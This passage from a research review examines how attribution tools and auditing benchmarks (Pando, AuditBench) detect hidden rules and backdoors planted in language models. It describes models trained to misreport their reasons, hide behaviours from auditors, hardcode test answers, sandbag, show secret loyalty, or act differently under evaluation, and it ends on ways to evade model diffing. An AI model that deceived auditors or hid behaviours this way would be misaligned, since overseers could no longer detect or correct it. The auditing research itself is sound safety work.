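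A second cue, harder to recognise, was the padding that engineers had added at the edges of pictures to make them square. The deep neural network relied partly on this padding to identify aeroplanes, for which it was mostly a uniform blue, like the sky. People who inspected the LRP maps by hand missed the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only by using a computer to sort the maps into clusters, one of which had high scores at the borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Clustering can therefore point an auditor to an unexpected pattern, but a person still has to work out what the pattern means.

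Adebayo and colleagues tested recognition more systematically. They compared maps on images without a cue. On images that contained one, they measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, both for models that relied on the cue and for models that did not. The table gives the similarity scores for a visible tag, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Method | Hand X-rays: relies / does not | Knee X-rays: relies / does not | Dog photographs: relies / does not |
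|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it. For dog photographs, IG scored 0.79 for models that used the tag and 0.77 for models that did not, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it. IG separated the two kinds of model well only on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass and lacks completeness, was the best at highlighting a real cue but also produced the most false alarms.

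The dummy axiom does not rule out these false alarms, because a network that barely uses a tag may still respond slightly to its pixels. All the methods also struggled when the cue was a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only some participants about possible spurious cues. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), participants who saw only the predictions of a classifier that relied on a cue gave it a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been told about possible cues.

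The maps seem to have made people more doubtful without convincing them to reject the model. Only one group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Its members knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names. SmoothGrad was the only feature-attribution method in this part of the study, so the results do not show whether people would do better with IG. But completeness would not help them recognize that a tag is irrelevant to a dog's breed.

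The third premise therefore holds only for some cues. It is most plausible when the cue is visible and obviously out of place, and when the auditor can test a suspicion by removing the cue. Cardozo and colleagues successfully trained a classifier on IG maps, which suggests that some failures come from how the maps are read.

### Tests on newer language models

Most of the evidence on triggers comes from image classifiers and small text classifiers. For images, BackX plants triggers and measures how well a range of attribution methods locate them, but no published benchmark appears to do this for modern large language models. The closest work consists of illustrations and partial tests. For example, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that IG scores concentrated on a planted trigger word but spread over a wider region when the trigger was not a word.

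High scores can also be misleading inside a language model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French when a trigger is present. It found that features in late layers can score high because they help produce French, even though changing them does not control the backdoor. Another approach traces a backdoored answer to the training examples that caused it, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found that gradient-based methods consistently did poorly at this.

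Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, looked for a cue that nobody had planted in the model. Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and they might behave better when they detect a test. Singh and Chaudhary asked Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium to classify 300 prompts as either an evaluation or real use, then used IG to find the words that pushed the answer toward each label.

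In the smaller model, the top 5% of words accounted for about 70% of the attribution, and most were formatting cues, such as multiple-choice option markers. In the larger model, the top 5% accounted for only about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that larger models rely more on the meaning of the whole prompt. This is plausible, since if a cue depends on many words together, the attribution would be spread among them. But noisy gradients could produce a similar spread, and without a known answer, we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

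IG's guarantee was also less relevant in this experiment. The researchers used the all-zero embedding as the baseline and set the scores of the surrounding instructions to zero, keeping only the scores for words in the prompt itself. Those scores no longer had to add up to the change in output. Another language model wrote the prompts and was told to include artificial details and test-like formatting, so it is not surprising that formatting stood out.

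Singh and Chaudhary followed up the scores with an intervention. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each answer and had a language model use it to rewrite 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluations. The rewriting changed the answer to "real use" for 60% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48% with Phi-3 Medium. They did not compare this with rewriting the prompts naturally without the dictionary, so the changes do not show that IG had identified the words that mattered.

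## Recovering a hidden decision rule when the model misexplains itself

The evaluation-awareness experiment had no known answer to check its scores against. Pando has one for every model because Zhong and colleagues planted the decision rules. Each rule determines every answer its model gives, so the hidden factor is active on any input the auditor examines. Pando therefore satisfies the first premise of the argument for axiomatic attribution and tests the other two, that the scores reflect the hidden rule and that the auditor can use them.

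### How the test works

All 720 models are versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They cover three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request violates a safety policy. Each case has ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as whether logging is on or off, and five are numbers, such as a risk estimate from 0 to 100.

Each rule is a decision tree that tests one field at a time until it reaches a yes or a no. To build each tree, Zhong and colleagues picked one to four fields at random, made every path test all of them, and assigned the answers at random while keeping yes and no roughly balanced. In the earlier oversight example, the tree tests only the oversight level, logging and the risk estimate, so the other seven fields don't affect the answer.

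Each model learned its rule from 100,000 cases written in about 1,000 different wordings. The researchers kept only models that scored above 95% on new cases in a wording absent from the training data. They trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation. There were three types:

- With no explanation, the model learned to answer only yes or no.
- With faithful explanations, it learned to add the true reason, such as "because logging = Off".
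- With false explanations, it learned to add a reason from a second tree that shares no fields with the first.

The auditing agent is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten random cases with the audited model's answers, usually with one tool's output on the same cases, and writes the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cases, and the agent's accuracy is the share of the audited model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. The agent's instructions stay the same except for notes on how to read a tool's output.

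### What a question would have revealed

A tool that looks inside a model can seem useful even when it reveals only what the model would have said if asked. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. To measure it, they included an agent that questions the model using a simple method called prefilling. The agent starts the model's reply with the model's own answer and the word "because", then lets the model continue for ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

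The models with faithful explanations show how misleading the confounder can be. RelP, which uses LRP's coefficients in place of gradients, raised the agent's accuracy on these models from 73.0% to 79.4%, its largest gain in any of the three conditions. But prefilling, which takes much less work, raised it to 81.8%. A study without the prefilling agent would have attributed RelP's 6.4-point gain to insight into the model.

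Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of the model's answers. The limit applies to the best possible predictor that already has the ten answered cases, the model's explanation and a new case. A tool's output can raise that predictor's accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the output adds about the model's answer to the new case.

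The limit is loose. By this formula, a gain of 4.7 percentage points requires only 0.0044 nats, less than a hundredth of the information in a coin toss. The limit also applies only to an ideal predictor. GPT-5.1 is not ideal, so a tool could help it just by pointing out a pattern it had overlooked in the ten cases.

### Results in the three conditions

The table gives the agent's accuracy, followed by its field F1, both in per cent. Field F1 combines the share of fields in the agent's inferred rule that are relevant with the share of relevant fields that the rule includes. An agent that names two of three relevant fields and no others scores 80%.

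| Added to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sample-only) | 75.0 / 61.6 | 73.0 / 60.1 | 75.0 / 64.2 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 / 65.7 | 81.8 / 80.5 | 73.1 / 56.2 |
| RelP | 79.7 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Gradient | 77.9 / 73.6 | 75.8 / 71.4 | 77.6 / 73.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 / 63.2 | 72.0 / 58.2 | 74.9 / 64.7 |
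| Logit lens | 74.6 / 62.1 | 72.8 / 60.4 | 75.5 / 65.1 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 / 62.4 | 73.5 / 61.6 | 75.1 / 63.4 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 / 60.2 | 70.7 / 57.0 | 75.5 / 65.6 |

The logit lens treats an intermediate layer's activations as if they were the model's final output and lists the words they make most likely. Token similarity lists the words whose embeddings most resemble those activations.

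Only RelP and the gradient beat the sample-only agent in all three conditions. Zhong and colleagues say the other internal tools stayed within about one point of the sample-only agent, but circuit tracing was 1.7 points below it without explanations and 2.3 below with faithful ones. The 90% confidence intervals on accuracy extend about two points either way, so several overlap. However, every agent saw the same models and the same ten cases, so the differences are more reliable than the overlap suggests.

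The false explanations misled the prefilling agent, as intended. It wrongly named fields from the false explanation 22% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. Its accuracy also fell below that of the agent that asked nothing. The RelP agent showed no significant bias towards those fields.

This is not quite the same as detecting that a model is lying. Apart from the prefilling agent, none of these agents saw the model's explanation, so they could not compare it with the attribution scores. A later agent that combined prefilling with RelP reached 79.5% on the models with false explanations, compared with 78.7% for RelP alone. It evidently coped with false explanations, but its task was still to predict answers, not to judge whether the explanations were true.

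A simple program provides a useful comparison. Tree voting generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and lets the rest vote on each new case. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the program uses nothing from inside the model. (The notes to their code list gradients as its tool, but the paper's description of the method involves none.)

Tree voting scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. On the models with false explanations, it matched RelP and beat the gradient. A program that knew the rule was a tree could therefore get much of attribution's gain in accuracy from the ten answers alone. The gain in naming fields is harder to explain this way, because tree voting's field F1 was 68.0% without explanations and 70.7% with false ones, well below RelP's.

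### Harder rules and fewer examples

The next table shows how the results without explanations depend on the number of fields in the rule. Each cell again gives accuracy and field F1.

| Fields in the rule | Sample-only | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 / 92.5 | 96.6 / 97.5 | 96.6 / 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 / 75.5 | 87.7 / 83.7 | 90.4 / 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 / 44.5 | 68.5 / 64.9 | 70.9 / 67.9 |
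| 4 | 57.2 / 34.0 | 58.6 / 48.3 | 60.8 / 56.7 |

When the decision tree uses four fields, RelP's agent beats the sample-only agent by 22.7 points at naming the fields but by only 3.6 points at predicting answers. Such a tree contains 15 tests, and the numeric tests also need the right thresholds, which attribution scores do not provide. On average, RelP's agent found only 46% of the relevant fields, though 81% of the fields it named were relevant.

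Some rules are simpler than their number of fields suggests. Because the final answers are random, both branches of a test can lead to the same answer, making the test irrelevant. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the car-buying models and found that a single field could reproduce 10 of the 20 two-field rules and 2 of the 20 three-field rules. Field F1 allows for this, since Zhong and colleagues count a field as relevant only if changing it alters the model's answer more than 1% of the time.

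Attribution helps an auditor most when answered cases are scarce. With three cases instead of ten, RelP led by about 10 points in accuracy, both without explanations and with false ones. Its lead shrank as the number of cases rose towards 50, but the methods ranked in much the same order.

Results for a single model can vary widely between runs. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on one three-field model, using the same ten cases each time. The agent's accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it proposed a structurally different rule in almost every run. On a one-field model, it found the correct rule in all five runs.

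### What the scores respond to

To find out why only the gradient methods helped, Zhong and colleagues analyzed the scores directly, without the agent. For the five two-valued fields in the car scenario, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from the field's identity, its value, and whether the rule used it. An auditor wants most of the variation to come from whether the rule used the field.

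Whether the rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, and which field it was accounted for 3%. For the gradient, the figures were 19% and 5%. The logit lens showed the opposite pattern, with 2% and 47%. It tended to give the same fields high scores whatever rule the model had learned. Zhong and colleagues conclude that tools like the logit lens reflect how a model represents the case, while gradients reflect how it makes the decision.

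The comparison is not entirely even, because for sparse autoencoders the researchers added up the activations of features whose written descriptions mention a field, so poor descriptions could hide a useful signal. One of the autoencoder tools ranked its features by gradient attribution, yet its descriptions almost never mentioned the fields of a car. Gradient attribution was evidently not enough when the auditor could not connect the scored features with the question.

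The two gradient methods had an advantage here because they scored the same ten fields that the agent had to choose among, and the scores came with a note that high-scoring fields were more likely to belong to the rule. This largely satisfies the third premise, that the auditor can recognise what the scores show.

Average scores for individual fields suggest why RelP did better than the plain gradient. With the gradient, a car's price scored 45.6 on average when the rule ignored it, while its colour scored only 25.8 when the rule used it, so an auditor who ranked the fields would often pick the wrong one. With RelP, every field scored higher on average when the rule used it (7.7 or more) than any field did when the rule ignored it (7.3 or less).

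An irrelevant field could still score nearly as high as a relevant one. In one model whose rule used only the car's condition, RelP gave condition a score of 7.85 and price 6.82. Long numbers such as prices tended to score highly even when irrelevant, probably because they take up more tokens and each token adds to the field's total.

### Which axioms the winning scores satisfy

Both methods explain the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The gradient method takes the gradient of this difference with respect to each token's embedding and uses the gradient's length as the token's attribution score. It then adds up these scores within each field.

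Pando's version of RelP may not count as an axiomatic method, even though RelP comes from a family of methods built around conservation. In the original version by Jafari and colleagues, the score keeps the sign of each contribution. The example output in Zhong and colleagues' paper instead describes each field's RelP score as a sum of token norms (lengths), which are never negative, and their code notes describe the tool as gradients computed with LRP's rules.

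Taking the length breaks conservation because lengths cannot be negative, while conserved relevance must sum to a negative number whenever the model answers no. Summing token scores within a field preserves conservation, since grouping signed scores does not change their total.

The length of the coefficients also discards how much a token contributed to the output, as a small linear example shows. Suppose a token's embedding has two numbers, with coefficients 3 and −4. If the embedding is (2, 1), the token's relevance is 6 − 4 = 2. If it is (1, 2), the relevance is −5, and if it is (4, 3), the relevance is 0. The length is 5 in all three cases because it measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in the token.

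Using lengths, which ignore sign, may suit Pando's question better. A field such as logging can push the answer towards yes when it is off and towards no when it is on. The agent received each field's average score over the ten cases, so signed contributions could cancel and make a decisive field look irrelevant, while lengths could not. The BackX experiments on image triggers are consistent with this, since gradient methods did better there when the researchers ignored signs.

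The gradient method also satisfies few of the other axioms. Using gradient lengths violates linearity, because a model and its exact negative have gradients of equal length, so their scores don't cancel even though the two models sum to zero. The method also violates sensitivity wherever the output is flat. It does satisfy the dummy axiom, and it satisfies implementation invariance if the embeddings count as the input.

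But an auditor's input is text, and implementation invariance also fails for text. Doubling every embedding in a simple network and halving the weights applied to them would leave every answer unchanged but halve the gradients with respect to the embeddings. RelP's lengths lack implementation invariance in any case, because LRP's rules depend on how the network is built.

Conservation could still have helped indirectly, by improving the coefficients before Pando computed their length. The comparison between RelP and the gradient is relevant here because the two methods differ mainly in their backward-pass rules. The version of RelP in the combined agent used all four transformer rules described earlier, including the attention rule that Jafari and colleagues left out of their experiments.

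However, RelP's advantage over the gradient was inconsistent. Without explanations, it was 3.9 points in the car scenario but only 0.7 for films and 0.9 for policy violations. Zhong and colleagues also trained car-buying models on two other formats, fixed prose and a list of fields and values. The gradient was more accurate than RelP in four of the six combinations of format and explanation type. Averaged over all six, RelP scored 76.5%, the gradient 76.4% and the sample-only agent 73.3%.

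So using gradients helped across formats, but adding LRP's rules helped only in some. Conservation may not be the reason they helped, because the rules also make gradients less noisy. Separating these effects would require switching the rules off one at a time on the same models.

Circuit tracing adds weak evidence that exact sums are not important. Its full graphs divide each feature's input exactly among its sources, but it was among the least useful tools. The evidence is weak because Zhong and colleagues had to filter and shorten the graphs to fit GPT-5.1's context window, so the agent never saw the complete sums.

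### The missing methods

Pando left out Integrated Gradients (IG) and Shapley values. Both would have been awkward to include, because the benchmark allows an agent only about ten runs of the model. Exact Shapley values for ten fields need the output for 1,024 combinations of fields per case, and IG needs gradients at 20 or more points.

An automated search for better methods did not fill the gap. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and discarded more than 45 attempts, including some based on attention weights, hidden states and probes. Its best agent, which combined RelP with prefilling, reached 82.7% in the car scenario, against 80.7% for RelP alone. Claude Code also proposed changing field values and observing how the model responded, but the researchers ruled this out because the benchmark does not allow modified inputs.

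That rule excludes a very effective way of finding the relevant fields. Zhong and colleagues established which fields mattered by changing each one 10,000 times while holding the others fixed. An auditor would need far fewer changes for a simple rule. If logging alone decides the answer, switching it on or off in a single case reveals this. Many such experiments could be done with the model runs needed to compute exact Shapley values.

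It is also unclear whether Shapley values would have done better. Suppose the oversight rule outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the baseline is a request with high oversight, logging on and a risk estimate of 40. For a request with low oversight, logging off and a risk estimate of 90, the output rises from 0 to 1, and Shapley values assign ⅓ to each of the three relevant fields. This is useful to an auditor who wants to know which fields matter.

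If logging is on, the answer is no. Every combination of this request with the baseline also has logging on, so the output is always 0. All ten fields therefore score 0, which satisfies completeness but doesn't help the auditor find the rule. If the baseline were the request that got a yes, logging would score −1 and the other fields 0, but the auditor would have to choose a suitable baseline before knowing the rule. A real model's output is continuous, so the failure would probably be less clear-cut, but the attribution scores would still depend on the baseline.

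### Small models and visible fields

Pando's fields make attribution easier than it would be in many audits. Each relevant fact appears in the prompt under its own name, so a score for a few tokens is a direct clue about the rule. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on features spread across the input or only implied by it. For example, a model might refuse a request because it infers that the user is a journalist, although no field states this.

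The models are also small, and each has a single planted behaviour. A larger model could use many facts at once, and the relevant scores might then stand out less clearly. The agent could not choose which cases to examine, whereas a real auditor usually can. Well-chosen cases might reduce the benefit of attribution by making the answers more informative, or increase it if the agent could use the scores to choose the next case.

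### Retraining the models

Another doubt concerns how the researchers planted the rules. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated whether common training methods make hidden behaviour unrealistically easy to find. The results depended strongly on the training method, the behaviour, the tool and the model's architecture, and they differed substantially even between models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. The paper covered the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, steering and a tool that describes activations in words, but not input attribution.

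Wang and colleagues tested Pando's models directly in October 2026. They took 80 car-buying models that give no explanations, which had learned their rules by imitating correct answers, and planted the same rules again using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both the original and DPO versions had to reach 95% accuracy on the rule.

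The original training noticeably damaged the models. On a test of chat quality, they scored 86% of what Gemma scored before any of this training. A language model could also tell their written reasoning on mathematics problems from Gemma's about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. After retraining, chat quality was about 94% of Gemma's, and the language model could tell the reasoning apart only about 55% of the time.

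Wang and colleagues then reran nine of Pando's tools on both versions. They tested whether the change in each tool's accuracy correlated with how much the model's general knowledge, chat quality, written reasoning and activations recovered. The table shows the share of the variation in each tool's change that these four measures explained, after controlling for rule depth. A positive number in the last column means the tool tended to improve more on models whose chat quality recovered more.

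| Tool | Variation explained | p-value | Coefficient for chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 25% | 0.0002 | +0.34 |
| Circuit tracing | 16% | 0.008 | +0.21 |
| RelP | 14% | 0.024 | −0.31 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 9% | 0.146 | +0.18 |
| Token similarity | 4% | 0.547 | −0.18 |
| Prefilling | 2% | 0.761 | −0.11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2% | 0.850 | −0.05 |
| Gradient | 1% | 0.907 | −0.08 |
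| Sample-only | 1% | 0.948 | −0.09 |

(The nearest-neighbour program copies the model's answer to the most similar of the ten cases.)

The clearest result was for the logit lens, which tended to improve most on models that recovered more of their chat quality and general knowledge. Some of its poor performance in Pando may therefore reflect damaged models. In one three-field model, where the car's brand largely determined the answer, the word "BMW" moved much nearer the top of the logit lens's lists after retraining, and the agent's average accuracy rose from about 60% to 72%.

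Circuit tracing's result was also significant but depended on a few individual models. RelP's was no longer significant after correcting for testing nine tools. RelP tended to gain less, or lose more, on the models whose chat quality recovered most. If that pattern is real, it would count against using RelP on undamaged models. The gradient showed no relationship.

These figures describe how changes in accuracy varied from model to model. They don't show whether a tool became more or less accurate on average, so they neither confirm nor overturn the gradient methods' lead. But they do weaken Zhong and colleagues' argument that Pando's failures are more informative than its successes, because a tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on an undamaged one, even if the planted rule is simple.

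Wang and colleagues recommend training with DPO rather than imitation, then averaging the trained model's weights with the original's. They advise against mixing ordinary chat data into the training because it made the models' written reasoning less natural. But more natural models are not consistently easier or harder to audit. In 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted medical biases, a relative of the logit lens revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy. For a bias about women's diagnoses, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their chat quality.

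## Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Pando's agent was told that each model followed a decision rule and which ten fields the rule might use. Auditors of a real model seldom have such a list. Researchers study this harder situation with auditing games, in which one party trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another party has to identify it.

Some games use human teams. In one described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward system. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. People who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, which makes it hard to compare tools. AuditBench instead uses an AI agent, which can start afresh with each tool.

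### How AuditBench plants and conceals behaviours

The 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies, while others depend on the context. One model gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. When another model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that just returns the tests' expected answers.

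Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Before concealment training, Sheshadri and colleagues measured confession rates of about 9% after transcript training and 51% after document training. They therefore had another AI system try to extract confessions, and rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing. Half of the models learned to imitate the rewritten replies. The other half went through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains a model away from the original confessions. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. Using both planting methods and both concealment methods for each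 of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the target model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses. A separate language model counts the audit as a success if any guess captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every target model in each of 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool.

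### Which tools helped the agent

Seven of the 12 tools need no access to the model's internals. Three of them let the agent prefill the model's response, have the model continue raw text with no chat formatting, or have it write the user's next message. Three more are "scaffolded" versions of these, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results at once. The seventh tool supplies summaries from Petri, an automated system that tests models in long conversations.

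The other five tools are white-box:

- Two kinds of steering add a fixed vector to the model's activations. One vector comes from the difference between honest and deceptive replies, the other from the difference between prefills that invite a confession and harmless ones.
- An SAE lists the features that are most active on 50 general prompts.
- The logit lens runs on the same prompts.
- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, describes them in words.

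The table gives the share of audits that succeeded, averaged over all 56 models, for the configurations with a published overall figure.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
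| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion had the best result, but its success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models that had learned concealment by imitation, and in 82.6% of audits of those that had gone through KTO. Each combination of training methods covers a quarter of the models, so the overall figure of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. Asking a model to continue raw text works better for recovering documents it has read than for recovering a habit it learned from conversations.

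White-box tools gave modest gains on the easiest models, which were document-trained with imitation-based concealment. The five tools averaged 46.9% on these models, against 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering scored about 11 points below chat, so the other four must have averaged around 51%. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering did best. On the corresponding transcript-trained models, the white-box average was within a point of chat. On KTO models, it was 3.5 points below chat after document training and 3.8 below after transcript training.

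None of these tools is an attribution method. The SAE tool ranks features by how active they are, whether or not they affect the output. The logit lens and activation oracles describe activations, and steering is an intervention. AuditBench therefore doesn't test Integrated Gradients, Shapley values or LRP, and its results are not evidence for or against their axioms.

With those methods, the agent would also have to choose which output to explain. When the agent asks a secretly loyal model about its goals, the model gives an ordinary answer, and a complete attribution would account only for that answer, so the first premise fails here too. Attribution might be more useful once the agent has seen something odd. For example, if a model has just praised poor work, high scores for the words "at Anthropic" in the prompt would be a good lead.

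### Why good evidence may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' outputs without the agent, by asking a language model whether the outputs contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because the agent neglects its tools or uses them poorly. In two thirds of the audits that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often prefilled words the model would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer makes these decisions.

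Misleading output also harms audits. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

Accurate evidence helps an auditor only if it suggests the right hypothesis. For the model that writes code to fit the tests, the SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the planted behaviour, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. For one document-trained model that is biased against AI regulation, the tool listed features about AI governance and regulation. These were enough of a hint for the agent to identify the bias in 8 of 16 audits, compared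 with 1 of 16 using chat alone. The agent identified it in 14 audits with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

These failures concern the third premise, that the auditor can recognise what the scores show. More accurate scores could reduce false leads, but they would not make an agent use a tool it had neglected or see what a programming feature implies.

Like the logit lens in Pando, these tools may describe what a model represents without identifying what causes its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation oracles, SAEs and a related tool on behaviours that nobody had planted. None of the three helped an AI agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The related tool describes activations in free text, and its descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6%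 of the edits that did change the behaviour.

### Tracing misaligned answers to features

Attribution is meant to estimate causes. OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it for this purpose in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025), which studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly. For some prompts, the model gave an acceptable answer on one attempt and a misaligned answer on another. The researchers collected 35 such pairs of answers.

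The researchers estimated how much each SAE feature had raised the probability of each answer, using the first-order formula behind attribution patching with the average activation as the baseline. They then subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one. A feature that represents the topic of the prompt should support both answers about equally, so most of its score cancels. The remaining difference, averaged over the prompt's tokens and over the pairs, indicates which features favoured the misaligned answer.

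OpenAI's earlier method instead picked the features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. A feature's activation can differ between the models without causing the misaligned behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the top 100 features from each method by steering. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, amplified it in an aligned model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was larger than with the earlier method.

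The result was similar for a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. This experiment used 148 pairs of answers. Unexpectedly, the same feature ranked first by attribution in both experiments. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "revolt", and steering with it produced inflammatory text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

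This is good evidence that attribution can find causes inside a model. However, the researchers needed examples of the unwanted behaviour to form the pairs, so the study would not have revealed a behaviour they didn't already know about. Also, only the attribution scores in the comparison used the contrast between good and bad answers to the same prompt, so some of the improvement may come from that contrast and not from the gradients.

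Steering is also a limited check. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could produce an answer, which a plain gradient finds, from features that did produce it, which must also have been active on the prompt. Amplifying a feature in another model tests only for the first kind. Suppressing it in the misaligned model comes closer to testing whether the feature produced that model's answer.

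Completeness can't explain the success, because the method doesn't satisfy it. Even if the gradient were constant, the scores would not sum to the change in output. For example, if two SAE features point in exactly the same direction and replacing the activation along that direction changes the output by 1, each feature gets a score of 1 and the scores sum to 2. The researchers typically use an SAE with two million features, so many features must overlap at least partly. They mention Integrated Gradients and LRP as possible refinements but didn't use either, so it is unknown whether a method with better guarantees would have found more.

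### Comparing a model with its original

When an auditor has both a suspect model and the model its developers started from, comparing the two can reveal what changed. This is called model diffing, and much of it can be done without attribution methods.

Kocher and colleagues run both models on ordinary web text and list the possible next words that the suspect model makes more likely than the original does at each position. They then count how often each word appears on these lists. A model trained on false facts about baking may make "cake" more likely even in a text about something else. This method found more relevant words than an established method that compares activations, and an AI agent given these words described the training more accurately. On models with many planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of them. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026),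 in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, also used only output scores. They amplified the difference between the two models while generating text, which recovered specific planted facts and did better than white-box methods.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on the AuditBench models. The first, a white-box method, subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of differences. It substantially outperformed earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. The second method amplifies differences in output scores and performed about as well. It can also work without the original model, by comparing against a safety-prompted model.

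*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) comes closest, within model diffing, to testing an axiomatic method. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin trained five backdoors into a four-billion-parameter model, including one that makes it bring up whales when the prompt contains a code and one that makes it take a negative view of Elon Musk. They then found the main directions in which the weights had changed and translated each direction into a ranked list of words. A method does well if a word naming the backdoor's behaviour appears near the top.

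The translation step can use LRP. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, improves on the logit lens by using gradients averaged over ordinary text to account for the later layers. A refinement, the J++-lens, computes those gradients with LRP's backward rules. It also sorts activations into eight groups and weights each group by how well it reveals the intermediate steps of unrelated tasks.

For the whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word was 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and 1st with the J++-lens, out of more than 72,000. The J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test LRP's rules and the weighted groups separately, so either could explain the gain over the J-lens.

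*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes only the backward pass of the J-lens and reports clearer results, including relevant concepts that the J-lens missed. LRP's rules therefore seem useful by themselves, at least for reading ordinary activations. But both works justify the rules by their effect on noise and errors, which otherwise build up from layer to layer, and neither tests whether conserving the total matters.

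### Two ways to evade a comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide their backdoors, and their two strategies illustrate both sides of implementation invariance.

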